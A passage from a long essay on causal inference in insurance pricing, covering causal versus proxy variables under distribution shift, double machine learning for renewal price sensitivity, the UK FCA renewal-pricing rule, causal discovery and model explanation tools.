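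Insurers also tend to measure causes badly. Nobody records motive directly, so the fraud insurer might have to rely on an indicator such as missed payments. Suppose motive has a variance of 1 and the indicator equals motive plus noise with a variance of 1. Predicting exaggeration from the indicator alone gives a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 0.67 from the traces alone. If a recession then raises everyone's motive by 2 units, the errors rise to 2.5 and 1.11. Predictions from the badly measured cause are less accurate and less stable than those from the well-measured consequence, as long as forgers do not tamper with the traces.

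A proxy can also be stable because the cause it stands in for changes slowly. A postcode doesn't cause accidents, but it may reflect traffic that the insurer has never measured. If traffic patterns change little, the postcode may predict claims well for years, and a model that omits it because it isn't a cause will predict them less well during that time.

### What happens on real data

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data such as surveys, loan files and hospital records. In each task, the training and test data differ in some known way. These are some of the drops in accuracy for carefully tuned boosted trees:

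| What the model predicts | What differs between training and test data | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.49 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.58 |
| Whether a low-income person has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.46 |
| Whether a patient in intensive care dies | Type of insurance | 6.30 |
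| Whether a household receives food stamps | Region | 2.39 |
| Whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.25 |

The researchers compared 19 training methods, including invariant risk minimisation, and none consistently beat ordinary boosted trees. Accuracy fell somewhat less on new data for the methods designed for robustness, but mainly because they were less accurate on familiar data to begin with. Across tasks and methods, accuracy on new data tended to rise with accuracy on familiar data (correlation 0.81). Accuracy also fell more where the share of positive outcomes had changed more.

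This benchmark compares ways of training a model, so it doesn't test whether causal variables work better than others. It also measures only how often yes-or-no predictions are correct, whereas a pricing model has to predict the level of expected claims. A model could rank customers as well as before and still set every premium 30% too low.

According to Reddy and colleagues, Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables in each of 16 datasets into four groups in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024): conservatively chosen causal variables, arguably causal variables, consequences of the outcome, and other variables. Models with all variables did better than models with only the causal or arguably causal ones, both on familiar data and in new environments.

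Reddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight of the TableShift datasets. "Arguably causal" here includes the conservative set, and "all" includes both. The table gives average accuracy in new environments:

| Training method | Causal only | Arguably causal | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
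| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREX | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

The conservative causal set did worst with every method. It also wasn't more stable, at least with XGBoost, whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points between familiar and new environments with the conservative set and by 8.2 points with all the variables. But the arguably causal set did slightly better than the full set with three of the five methods. It also did much better than the conservative set, which suggests that leaving out real causes harms predictions more than including a few doubtful ones. The averages come from five random settings of each method rather than tuned ones, so small differences mean little, and the low scores of invariant risk minimisation and VREX may partly reflect poor settings.

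Reddy and colleagues explain these results by hidden confounding. If the distribution of an unmeasured confounder differs between environments, the relation between causes and outcome will differ too. Additional variables can help by acting as proxies for the confounder. The simulation with the hidden variable fits this explanation, as does an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues, who suggested collecting variables that make the outcome's relation to the inputs more stable.

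The evidence for hidden confounding in the real datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found that the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them differed between environments, and took these differences as signs of a hidden confounder. But a change in the mechanism that produces the outcome could contribute to the same pattern. For instance, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, and these can affect who receives food stamps without affecting the recorded inputs.

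They measure concept shift by how much information the environment gives about the outcome once the inputs are known. For a yes-or-no outcome, this can't exceed 1 bit, but the reported values are around 2 for seven of the eight datasets. The estimates are probably unreliable, so they can't establish how much of the shift was concept shift. In an exploratory analysis of their benchmark, Gardner and colleagues found some signs that changes in the inputs mattered more than changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

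### A system that uses causes as a guide

The strongest recent result in favour of causal structure comes from *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that constructs new variables from existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns or dividing one by another. The system first estimates a causal diagram from the data and sorts the columns into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then searches for combinations, favouring direct causes, and keeps those that improve predictions on held-out data.

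The researchers tested CAFE on US census data, comparing it with the raw columns and with GRFG, which also builds variables automatically but without causal guidance. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Task and shift | Raw columns | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
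| Income, California to Ohio | 0.811 to 0.688 (−15.2%) | 0.812 to 0.633 (−22.1%) | 0.799 to 0.737 (−7.8%) |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.809 to 0.666 (−17.7%) | 0.750 to 0.392 (−47.8%) | 0.804 to 0.765 (−4.9%) |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.688 to 0.597 (−13.2%) | 0.757 to 0.371 (−50.9%) | 0.789 to 0.721 (−8.6%) |

In all three tests, CAFE had the best score on new data and the smallest drop from its score on familiar data. In the two tests that moved between states, it did slightly worse than the raw columns on familiar data but beat them by a larger margin on new data. GRFG did worse than the raw columns on new data in every test, which suggests that searching harder for correlations can reduce accuracy when conditions change.

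This contradicts Nastl and Hardt less directly than it seems to. CAFE never removes a variable merely because the diagram classes it as non-causal. Its scoring gives such variables a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for direct causes, so it is closer to the fraud model that gave the traces a small weight than to the one that didn't use them.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage on census data comes from the causal diagram, because the census tests don't include a version of CAFE that runs the same search without it. The researchers did make such a comparison for ordinary predictive performance on other datasets. Sorting columns by correlation improved results by 2 to 6% over sorting them at random, while sorting them by the estimated causal diagram improved them by 5 to 12%. The diagram therefore seems to contain useful information, but this comparison doesn't measure its effect when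 conditions change.

The raw-column model may also have been easy to beat. It used XGBoost with default settings, and its score fell by 15.2% between California and Ohio. The tuned boosted trees in TableShift lost only 1.25 percentage points on a similar income task when the region changed. The two tests use different regions and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify testing against a tuned model.

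The researchers also tested when CAFE stops helping. They first removed true causes from a simulated version of an industrial dataset with a known causal structure. CAFE was 4.3% ahead of GRFG with one cause missing and 1.2% ahead with three missing. They then changed the mechanism that produces the outcome. CAFE kept its advantage under small and moderate changes but lost it under the largest one. Both results are what one would expect from the invariance argument.

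### Does generalisation require causal structure?

Fokoué makes a much stronger claim than these results support. He presents a theorem that any algorithm with guaranteed performance in new environments must encode causal structure, at least implicitly. According to the theorem, a model that uses only causal features has the lowest error achievable with those features in every environment. A model that also uses spurious features, whose relation to the outcome varies between environments, does worse than that in at least one environment.

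The fraud example is a counterexample to the second part as stated. Suppose the traces can shift by up to 1 unit in either direction. Their relation to exaggeration then varies between environments, so they count as spurious. But the model that uses them has an error of at most 0.75, while the causal model has an error of 1. Fokoué proves that the relation changes in some environment and that this makes the model's predictions there worse than they could be, but not that the model becomes worse than one that ignores the feature. That requires the environments to differ enough, and the theorem gives no threshold.

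The proof also treats any feature with an invariant relation to the outcome as causal. A postcode that predicted claims equally well in every environment would count as causal, even though moving house might not change anyone's driving. The proof therefore supports only the weaker claim that a model needs stable relations to be reliable everywhere, which few people would dispute. It does not show that those relations are causal in the sense that matters for a discount or a safety programme.

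The theorem's guarantee for causal models also depends on assumptions. The model has to include the relevant causes, and the outcome's equation has to stay the same in every environment. Higher repair costs or an unmeasured change in traffic would violate these assumptions.

Fokoué supports the theorem with simulations in which the spurious relation reverses. In one, colour agrees with the correct label 98% of the time during training and 2% of the time in the test. An ordinary model's accuracy falls to 14%, while a model that uses only the causal feature, shape, stays near 85%. In another simulation, the ordinary model's error grows about eighteenfold and the causal model's hardly changes. But only the causal model is given a common cause of the misleading feature and the outcome, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of causal reasoning from the benefit of having an important extra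 variable.

Relying on correlations can be disastrous in these simulations but often isn't in the benchmarks, most likely because the two involve different kinds of change. The benchmark environments are real places, years and groups, many of which differ only moderately, and few of the available variables are consequences of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues note that the inputs cause the outcome in 11 of the 16 datasets that Nastl and Hardt used, and that only a few inputs are consequences of it in the other five. Such data contain little that resembles forged documents. The variables outside the conservative causal set are probably often stable proxies or causes that the set omits, and removing those will usually make predictions worse.

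If this explanation is right, causal variables should predict better than other variables when the insurer has measured most of the important causes, the outcome's mechanism stays the same, and the other variables change a lot. Large changes are most likely when someone has a reason to make them. For example, fraudsters want their documents to look normal, and customers want discounts. Income patterns differ between California and Ohio, but not because people are trying to influence an insurer.

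Testing the explanation would require data from before and after a change of this kind. For example, researchers could take thoroughly investigated fraud claims from before and after forgers adopted a new technique, along with good measurements of motive, and compare models based on motive, on traces and on both. If the traces had shifted a lot and the model based on both still predicted fraud best, the case for restricting fraud models to causes would be much weaker. If it no longer did, the benchmarks would have left out the changes that matter most to an insurer. None of the benchmarks described here contains insurance claims, and their shifts come from comparing groups, places and periods rather than from people deliberately changing what a model relies on.

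## Models built to estimate causal effects, and where they fail

To set a renewal price, an insurer needs to know how many more customers would leave if it charged more. This is probably the causal question insurers ask most often, and some methods are designed to answer it from past data. These methods can remove a lot of bias, but they depend on price variation that many insurers don't have, and a correct estimate can become wrong when the market changes.

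Let Y be 1 if a customer renews and 0 if not, and let W be the price change, so that a 10% rise is 0.10. The insurer wants to know β, the change in the probability of renewing per unit of W. If β is −0.5, a 10% rise lowers that probability by 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so 5 fewer customers in 100 renew.

### Matching customers on their chance of a rise

Insurers don't set prices at random, so comparing customers who got large rises with customers who got small ones can easily give the wrong answer. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* covers 71,522 Dutch motor renewals from 2017 to 2019, of which 28.87% ended with the customer leaving. It divides the price changes, which ran from −9.28% to +27.01%, into five bands of equal size. The average premium before the insurer adjusted it for competition was €328 in the band with the largest rises and €607 in the band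 with the smallest changes. People with expensive policies have more to gain from shopping around, so a raw comparison mixes the effect of the rise with the effect of the premium.

The study makes the groups comparable with propensity scores, here each customer's probability of landing in price band t given the recorded characteristics x:

π(t, x) = P(T = t | X = x)

Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 30% chance of landing in the highest band, and about 300 do. Two customers with the same score may differ greatly, but the 300 will have the same mix of ages, premiums and risk levels as the other 700, apart from random variation. The insurer can therefore match customers on one number instead of on every characteristic. This still requires overlap and no unmeasured confounder.

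For each customer and each band the customer was *not* in, the study finds the ten customers in that band with the closest scores and draws ten of their responses at random, with replacement. This produces ten versions of the missing data, and a logistic regression fitted to each gives ten estimates. The final estimate is their average, with this variance:

total variance = average variance within versions + (1 + 1/10) × variance between versions

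The second term allows for the fact that nobody knows how the customer would really have responded.

There is also a continuous version, which estimates a probability distribution over all possible price changes instead of five bands. It then uses boosted trees to predict who leaves. The two versions differ a lot in how comparable they make the customers. This is the average premium in each band, before and after each adjustment:

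| Price change | Before | After matching by band | After continuous adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.28% to 1.53% | €607 | €490 | €567 |
| 1.53% to 6.06% | €637 | €481 | €558 |
| 6.06% to 8.58% | €448 | €471 | €449 |
| 8.58% to 12.58% | €364 | €468 | €458 |
| 12.58% to 27.01% | €328 | €457 | €359 |

Matching by band reduces the largest gap from €309 to €33, while the continuous version reduces it only to €208.

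### What the Dutch study found

Customers were generally more likely to leave after larger premium increases, but the pattern was irregular around small price changes. The study suggests that people react to learning that their premium has changed as well as to the size of the change, which would explain why insurers often prefer to leave premiums unchanged.

More surprisingly, customers were more likely to leave if their policy was already among the cheapest on the market. The study's explanation is that people who buy cheap policies tend to compare prices. That seems plausible, but it means this part of the result reflects who buys cheap policies rather than an effect of the low price. An insurer that made its policies less competitive to keep customers would be treating a correlation as a cause, even though the correlation came from a causal model.

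The study then searches for the renewal prices that would have maximized expected profit. With five bands, it finds up to 19.63% more profit without losing more customers than the insurer actually lost. With continuous price changes, it finds 102.07% more profit, with lapses falling to 19.65%.

I would be careful with the second number in particular.

The gain in predicted profit comes from the continuous version, which did less to make the customers comparable. The study attributes the gain to that version distinguishing between price changes within a band, and predicted profit does fall substantially when the study restricts it to five prices. But no insurer has charged the proposed prices, so both figures are predictions. An optimiser also selects the combinations of customer and price with the highest predicted profit, so it tends to select those where the model most overestimates profit.

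The study can't test for a hidden confounder, but it argues that one is unlikely because the insurer calculated its prices from characteristics in the data. This is reasonable, but the more completely those characteristics determine the price, the harder it is to find similar customers who were charged differently.

### Double machine learning

Double machine learning makes this problem easy to see, because it works directly with the part of the price that customer data can't explain. Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, describe the basic version with two equations:

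Y = βW + g(X) + V_Y

W = m(X) + V_W

Here X is the customer data, g and m can be complicated functions, and the V terms are noise. For given customer data, the expected outcome is βm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation removes g:

Y − E[Y | X] = β × (W − E[W | X]) + V_Y

So the insurer doesn't need to know the shape of g. It needs two good predictions, and it gets them as follows:

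1. Split the renewals at random into, say, five parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other four parts, train one model to predict from customer data whether someone renews, and another to predict the price change from the same data.
3. Apply both models to the part set aside, and subtract the predictions from what actually happened.
4. Regress the remainder of the outcome on the remainder of the price change. The slope is an estimate of β.
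5. Do the same for each of the other parts and average the five slopes.

Suppose the models predict a 6% price rise for a customer and a 0.85 probability that she renews. She gets a 9% rise and leaves, so her price remainder is 0.03 and her outcome remainder is −0.85. If customers with positive price remainders tend to have negative outcome remainders, the slope is negative.

The method sets part of the data aside because a flexible model can partly memorise the renewals it was trained on, which would make their remainders misleadingly small. It uses two models because their errors multiply. Roughly, if each misses 10% of the confounding it should capture, about 1% of the original bias remains. Since the random split can affect the estimate, Fuhr and colleagues also recommend repeating the procedure and taking the median.

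Fuhr and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known effect, using 100 datasets for each setting. In the basic setting, with 1,000 records and several nonlinear confounders, the median estimate was off by about 1% with boosted trees, 2% with random forests or neural networks, and 3% with generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each variable. The choice of model can matter a great deal. Lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak variables, did hardly better than no adjustment when the confounders had a U-shaped influence. Yet lasso was among the most common choices in the 36 published applications they reviewed. Of those 36, 27 tried only one kind of model.

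When the simulation included a hidden confounder, every method missed the true effect. The flexible methods came closer because they still adjusted properly for the other confounders.

Adjusting for the wrong column can be worse than leaving one out. Suppose an insurer's retention team phones customers who got a large price rise or asked to cancel, and the data record the call. Both the price and the decision to leave affect who gets called, so adjusting for the call creates a false relation between price and leaving. In a simulation where every available column was of this kind, only a plain regression that ignored them all estimated the effect correctly, and methods that were better at adjusting had larger errors.

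Fuhr and colleagues also describe a study by Gordon and colleagues (2022), which used double machine learning to estimate effects of Facebook advertising that randomised trials had already measured. The method's estimates were closer to the trial results than those from a naive comparison, but didn't match them, because Facebook hadn't recorded all the data it used to decide who saw the adverts. An insurer would have the same problem if, for example, its call centre gave discounts for reasons nobody wrote down.

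### When prices follow a formula

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how much the price varies between similar customers. The standard error is approximately:

standard error = SD of unexplained renewals / (√n × SD of unexplained price changes)

SD is the standard deviation. Take 100,000 renewals with 15% lapses, and suppose customer data explain little of who leaves. The SD of the outcome is then √(0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.357, and dividing by √100,000 gives 0.00113. The rest depends on the price variation. If the true β is −0.5 and the estimate happens to be exactly right, the insurer will see the following:

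| SD of unexplained price changes | Standard error of β | 95% interval for β | Customers lost per 100 after a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.023 | −0.54 to −0.46 | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| 2 points | 0.056 | −0.61 to −0.39 | 3.9 to 6.1 |
| 1 point | 0.113 | −0.72 to −0.28 | 2.8 to 7.2 |
| 0.5 points | 0.226 | −0.94 to −0.06 | 0.6 to 9.4 |

The bottom row shows what an insurer might have if its prices follow a formula and differ between similar customers only through rounding and occasional exceptions. With 100,000 renewals, the insurer can barely tell the effect from zero. It would need 100 times as many, or 10 million, to get the precision of the top row.

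Bias is a bigger problem still. Suppose half the customers have a relative insured with the same company, which isn't in the data. They are 2 percentage points more likely to renew, and the call centre gives them prices that are 0.2 points lower. The bias in β is the covariance that this creates between price and renewal, divided by the variance of the unexplained price changes:

bias = −(0.25 × 0.02 × 0.002) / SD²

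The bias is a negligible −0.004 when the SD is 5 points, but it is −0.4 when the SD is 0.5 points, so the insurer would estimate an effect of about −0.9 instead of −0.5. When there is little ordinary variation in price, exceptions make up much of the variation that is left, and they are usually not made at random.

This complicates one piece of advice from Fuhr and colleagues. If two versions of the method disagree, they suggest trusting the one that better predicts the treatment and the outcome. That makes sense for removing confounding. But if a model predicts an insurer's prices almost perfectly, there is almost no remaining price variation from which to estimate an effect. Including variables that influence the price but not the customer's decision makes this worse, because it removes variation that wasn't confounded. In the simulations, including such variables increased both the standard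 errors and the bias.

An insurer that sets prices by formula can create the variation it needs by changing some prices at random. Without those random changes, it may be better to report that the data don't determine the effect than to report an estimate of −0.5.

### Why a correct estimate may not carry over

Suppose an insurer has estimated β well and wants to use it for a new sales channel. If customers differ in how they respond to price, β is an average over the customers it had. For a new population, the insurer needs to weight the groups differently:

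β_new = Σₓ P_new(X = x) × β(x)

Suppose β is −0.8 for customers who came through a price-comparison site and −0.2 for everyone else. If each group is half the portfolio, the average β is −0.5. If the insurer expands on comparison sites until they supply 80% of its customers, the average becomes 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.68. The insurer then loses 6.8 customers in 100 after a 10% price rise, instead of 5.

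This works only if β stays the same within each group. It might not, since people's response to a price also depends on what else they can buy. The Dutch renewal study compares its results with those of Guelman and Guillén (2014), who developed the approach it extends. In Guelman and Guillén's portfolio, only 5.92% of customers lapsed, the lapse rate rose more slowly with price than in the Dutch data, and there was no irregular pattern around small price changes. An insurer could weight the Dutch customers to match the ages and premiums in the other portfolio and still misestimate how its customers respond to price.

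The effect can also change within one market. Before 2022, many British insurers charged loyal customers more than new ones. According to a market study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), some firms identified the customers most likely to renew and raised their prices every year, a practice known as price walking. The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) reports that, for a typical motor risk, new customers paid £285 on average and customers of more than five years paid £370.

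Since 1 January 2022, the FCA's *ICOBS 6B.2 Setting renewal prices* has prohibited home and motor insurers from setting "a renewal price that is higher than the equivalent new business price", which is what the firm would charge the same person as a new customer. When firms calculate that price, they also must not systematically discriminate between customers based on how long they have been with the firm, according to the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules* (2023).

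The FCA says the rules aren't intended to affect how insurers price risk, so a claims model from 2021 could in principle have stayed in use. But the intervention that an old renewal model described, raising the renewal price above the price for new customers, was no longer legal. Before the rules, an insurer could raise one customer's renewal price from £300 to £330 and still quote £300 to a new customer with the same risk. Afterwards, it had to quote the new customer at least £330. Customers' alternatives were also different, because other insurers' prices for new customers had changed.

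Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared prices from 2019–2021 with prices from 2022 to early 2024, using data from 16 home and 13 motor insurers:

| Average price | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
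| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

New customers paid much more for both home and motor insurance, while existing customers paid about the same for home and slightly more for motor. Inflation contributed to the changes, but the savings from switching had probably shrunk.

Customers' behaviour changed too. Between 2020 and 2022, newer customers became more likely to leave and long-standing ones less likely, in both home and motor insurance. The overall share of customers who left barely moved, from 26% to 25% in home insurance and from 39% to 40% in motor, so an insurer that monitored only these rates would have missed the change. Chan and colleagues attribute it to fairer prices for loyal customers and to another part of the reform, which made it easier to cancel automatic renewal. They didn't estimate price sensitivity, so the figures don't show how much β changed, and the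 pandemic makes 2020 an unusual year for comparison. But the figures do show that the relation between how long people have been customers and whether they stay can change.

### Estimating the effect of the rule itself

The rule applied to every insurer at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Chan and colleagues instead grouped policies by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, and measured each group's exposure to the rule by how steeply its profit margin had risen with customer tenure before 2022. They then tested whether prices changed differently after the rule in the more exposed groups. Prices in the more and less exposed groups had moved in parallel beforehand, which supports the comparison.

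The rule lowered motor prices by an estimated £6.63 per policy, with an interval from £0.68 to £12.59. In the raw data, average motor prices rose from £445.46 to £497.90. This increase came largely from inflation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have given the rule's effect the wrong sign. The estimated effect for home insurance was not significant. The motor estimate amounts to about £1.6 billion over ten years. The regulator had forecast £2.5 billion, which is within the estimate's range of £163 million to £3.0 billion.

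The method's estimate could be too high or too low if the least exposed groups were also affected. An insurer that had never charged loyal customers more still competed with insurers that had, and it may have changed its own prices in response. This problem would apply to most changes affecting a whole market.

The evaluation also contains a good example of selection. After the rule, average margins still rose somewhat with how long customers had stayed, but the supervisors found that most firms could validly explain this without having broken the rule. Customers who choose a policy on price are more likely to leave for a cheaper one than customers who choose it for other reasons. If an insurer earns a higher margin on the second group from the first day, its average margin will rise with how long customers have stayed, even if it never raises anyone's price for being loyal.

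### Learning the diagram from data

All these methods require someone to decide which columns are confounders and which are consequences. Causal discovery is an attempt to learn this from the data. A common type of algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes the connection between two variables if they are unrelated, either overall or among records with the same values of some other variables. It then uses patterns in the data to work out the direction of the remaining connections. In the flat-roof example, roof type and upkeep are unrelated among houses in general but related among the houses the insurer accepted. That pattern implies that both influence acceptance.

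Often there is no such pattern, as with the telematics table, which fitted two diagrams equally well. The algorithm then leaves the directions open.

The basic version also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, that there are no causal loops, and that effects don't cancel out. Some versions allow for hidden causes, but they leave more of the diagram undecided. The assumption about cancelling may sound harmless, but insurance prices can easily violate it. Suppose a claim last year raises the renewal price by 10%, which makes a customer 5 percentage points less likely to stay (β = −0.5). Suppose it also makes customers 5 points *more* likely to stay at any given price, because other insurers would charge them more. The true diagram has three arrows:

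claim → price change, price change → renewal, claim → renewal

The two effects of a claim cancel out, so claims and renewals are unrelated in the data, and the algorithm removes the connection between them. It still finds that each is related to the price change. Two unrelated variables that are both connected to a third are exactly the pattern that reveals direction, so it concludes:

claim → price change ← renewal

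According to this diagram, the customer's decision to renew causes the price change. This is clearly wrong, because the price change comes before the decision. Telling the algorithm the order of events is usually worthwhile, but many pairs of columns in an insurance file have no clear order.

The algorithm can also miss a relation when effects only partly cancel. Suppose a claim directly lowers the chance of renewal by 4 percentage points, but partial cancellation leaves customers with a claim only 1 point less likely to renew. If 10% of customers had a claim and about 85% renew, the standard error of this difference is about 1.2 points with 10,000 renewals and 0.4 points with 100,000. The algorithm will usually miss the relation in the smaller file and find it in the larger one. Two insurers with identical customers but files of different sizes could therefore get different diagrams, as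 could one insurer that runs the algorithm before and after a merger. Since the algorithm uses each decision in later steps, one missed relation can also reverse arrows elsewhere in the diagram.

For these reasons, an estimated diagram is more useful for raising questions than for choosing which columns to adjust for. An insurer can rerun the algorithm on random samples of its records and note which arrows keep appearing, but a hidden confounder can make an arrow appear consistently even when it is wrong.

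Another approach is to have a large language model propose the arrows from the names and descriptions of the columns. It can supply background knowledge that isn't in the data, such as that renewal letters go out before customers decide. But its answers depend on what people have written about similar variables, which may not apply to this insurer. This ability is also hard to test fairly, because a published diagram for a well-known dataset may be in the model's training data. A better test would use unpublished diagrams and compare the answers with and without meaningful column names, since a model that needs the names is relying on recall rather than inference.

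For renewal pricing, the most important arrows missing from the causal graph are likely to be specific to the insurer, such as those showing why its call centre gave some customers a discount. A language model can suggest that such discounts might exist, but the insurer has to ask the people who approved them to find out who received them and why.

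## What explanation tools reveal about the relations a model has learned

The arrows in a causal diagram are visible, so anyone can dispute them. A boosted-tree model may consist of thousands of small trees, so the insurer has to extract the relations the model has learned before anyone can document or challenge them. The IAIS suggests tools for this but warns that even the best have limitations.

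### The questions that the tools answer

A GLM's coefficients already show the relations it has learned. Each coefficient compares the predictions for two customers who differ in one factor and share all the others *in the model*. For the 10,000 telematics customers in the earlier example, a GLM with the device as its only factor multiplies the claim frequency of drivers who have one by 7.5/11.7, or 0.64. If the insurer adds a column for carefulness, the multiplier becomes 1. Neither multiplier is a mistake, but only the second compares drivers who are equally careful.

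Boosted trees have no coefficients, so analysts change the inputs and watch the predictions. Suppose a model charges these premiums, and a quarter of the customers fall into each cell:

| | Ordinary car | Powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or older | €300 | €400 |
| Under 25 | €500 | €900 |

The average premium is €525. Lena is 22, has a powerful car and pays €900.

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes when the analyst overwrites one column for everybody:

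PD(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ h(x, cᵢ)

Here h is the model's prediction, N is the number of customers and cᵢ stands for customer i's other characteristics. If every customer has a powerful car, the average prediction is (400 + 900)/2 = €650. If every customer has an ordinary one, it is (300 + 500)/2 = €400. The difference is €250.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here they divide the gap between Lena's premium and the average premium among her characteristics. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the factors in the set S have Lena's values and the others vary as they do across the portfolio. With d factors, the value for factor j is:

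φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × (v(S and j) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of factors in S. In effect, the formula adds Lena's characteristics one at a time, notes how much the prediction changes when j joins, and averages over all possible orders. With two factors there are only two orders. The average prediction is €525 with neither factor fixed, €700 with only her age, €650 with only her car and €900 with both:

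car = ½ × (650 − 525) + ½ × (900 − 700) = €162.50

age = ½ × (700 − 525) + ½ × (900 − 650) = €212.50

The two values add up to €375, which is exactly the gap between €900 and €525.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a customer's data that would bring the prediction into a target range. If Lena wants to pay less than €600, she could switch to an ordinary car. Turning 25 would also lower her premium enough, but she can't change her age, so a useful search has to hold such factors fixed.

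| Tool | Question | Answer for the powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | How much does the average premium change if every customer's car changes? | €250 |
| Shapley value | How much of the gap between Lena's premium and the average goes to her car? | €162.50 |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would bring Lena's premium below €600? | An ordinary car, which saves her €400 |

All three answers are correct for the same model. Anyone who asks how much the car "matters" has to say which question they mean.

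### When a curve is also a causal effect

These calculations used no claims data. They need only the trained model and a list of customers, so an insurer could delete its claims data after training and get the same explanations. The tools therefore describe how the model's output depends on its inputs, but they don't show whether claims depend on those inputs in the same way. If the model has learned a misleading correlation, an accurate explanation will include it.

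Among explanation tools, partial dependence comes closest to measuring a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019) observe in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that its formula is identical to the back-door adjustment formula used in the telematics example. If the model includes both the device and carefulness, overwriting the device column gives an average claim frequency of 10% whether everybody has a device or nobody does, so the curve is correctly flat. If the model leaves out carefulness, the average is 7.5% when everybody has a device and 11.7% when nobody does.

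The curve equals the causal effect only if the other columns in the model meet the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a chain of arrows between factor and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the factor, such as device ← carefulness → claims. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, the other columns must block all such paths and must not include any consequence of the factor. The model also has to predict well for every combination of values that the average includes. If an analyst sets "years without a claim" to 15 for everybody, some of the resulting drivers are 19 years old, and the training data contain no such driver. As with any causal effect, changing the factor in reality must also mean something definite.

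*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion. The telematics table shows why, because the curve is just as flat if the device makes people careful, even though there is then a real reduction of 4.2 percentage points.

A model can also meet the criterion for some factors but not others. Suppose people who move to the countryside drive more, and driving more leads to more claims. In a model with both location and mileage, the mileage curve may well show the effect of driving less. But the location curve is calculated with everyone's mileage held at its recorded value, so it leaves out the extra driving that a move would bring. An insurer that wants to read its curves causally has to justify that reading for each curve separately.

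### Two factors that always coincide

Suppose every customer in an insurer's records either lives in the city and parks on the street, or lives in a suburb and has a garage. The two groups are equally large. City customers cost €500 a year in claims and suburban customers cost €400. Three models fit these records equally well:

- Model A charges €400, plus €100 for street parking.
- Model B charges €400, plus €100 for living in the city.
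- Model C charges €400, plus €50 for each.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium with both factors | €500 | €500 | €500 |
| Premium with neither | €400 | €400 | €400 |
| Premium with street parking only | €500 | €400 | €450 |
| Shapley value of street parking, for a customer with both | €50 | €0 | €25 |
| How a customer with both gets down to €400 | Rent a garage | Move to a suburb | Do both |

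A suburban customer who parks on the street would then be quoted €500, €400 or €450, depending on which model the insurer uses. Each explanation is faithful to its model, but customers would get different advice from each, and the insurer can't tell from its records which is right. More records from the same two kinds of customer wouldn't help. The insurer needs claims data from people with only one of the factors, or outside knowledge of how street parking affects cars.

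Some versions of Shapley values make the problem harder to notice. They average only over customers who share the characteristics already fixed, so they never combine a suburb with street parking. They give each factor €25 under all three models, even though Model A doesn't use the city column.

Small technical details, rather than anyone's judgement about what causes claims, determine which model the insurer gets. When two questions split the customers equally well, a boosted-tree program must select one, perhaps the one whose column comes first. A regression that penalises the squares of its coefficients divides the €100 evenly between two coefficients, because 50² + 50² is less than 100².

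### How much equally accurate models can differ

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. A model that has learned the right relations may be just as accurate as the others, but nothing in the procedure favors it. In the fraud example, by contrast, the model that used forgeable traces was more accurate before the forgers changed their methods.

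To measure the problem, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off the computer's random choices, and then tested them under changed conditions. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

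D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example is closer to insurance because it uses linear models with overlapping columns. Many genetic variants are almost perfectly correlated, so researchers usually keep one from each cluster, much as an actuary might keep a car's power and drop its weight. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure by keeping different variants. All did about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British", and their ranking on the British data was only weakly related to their ranking on the new data (rank correlation 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

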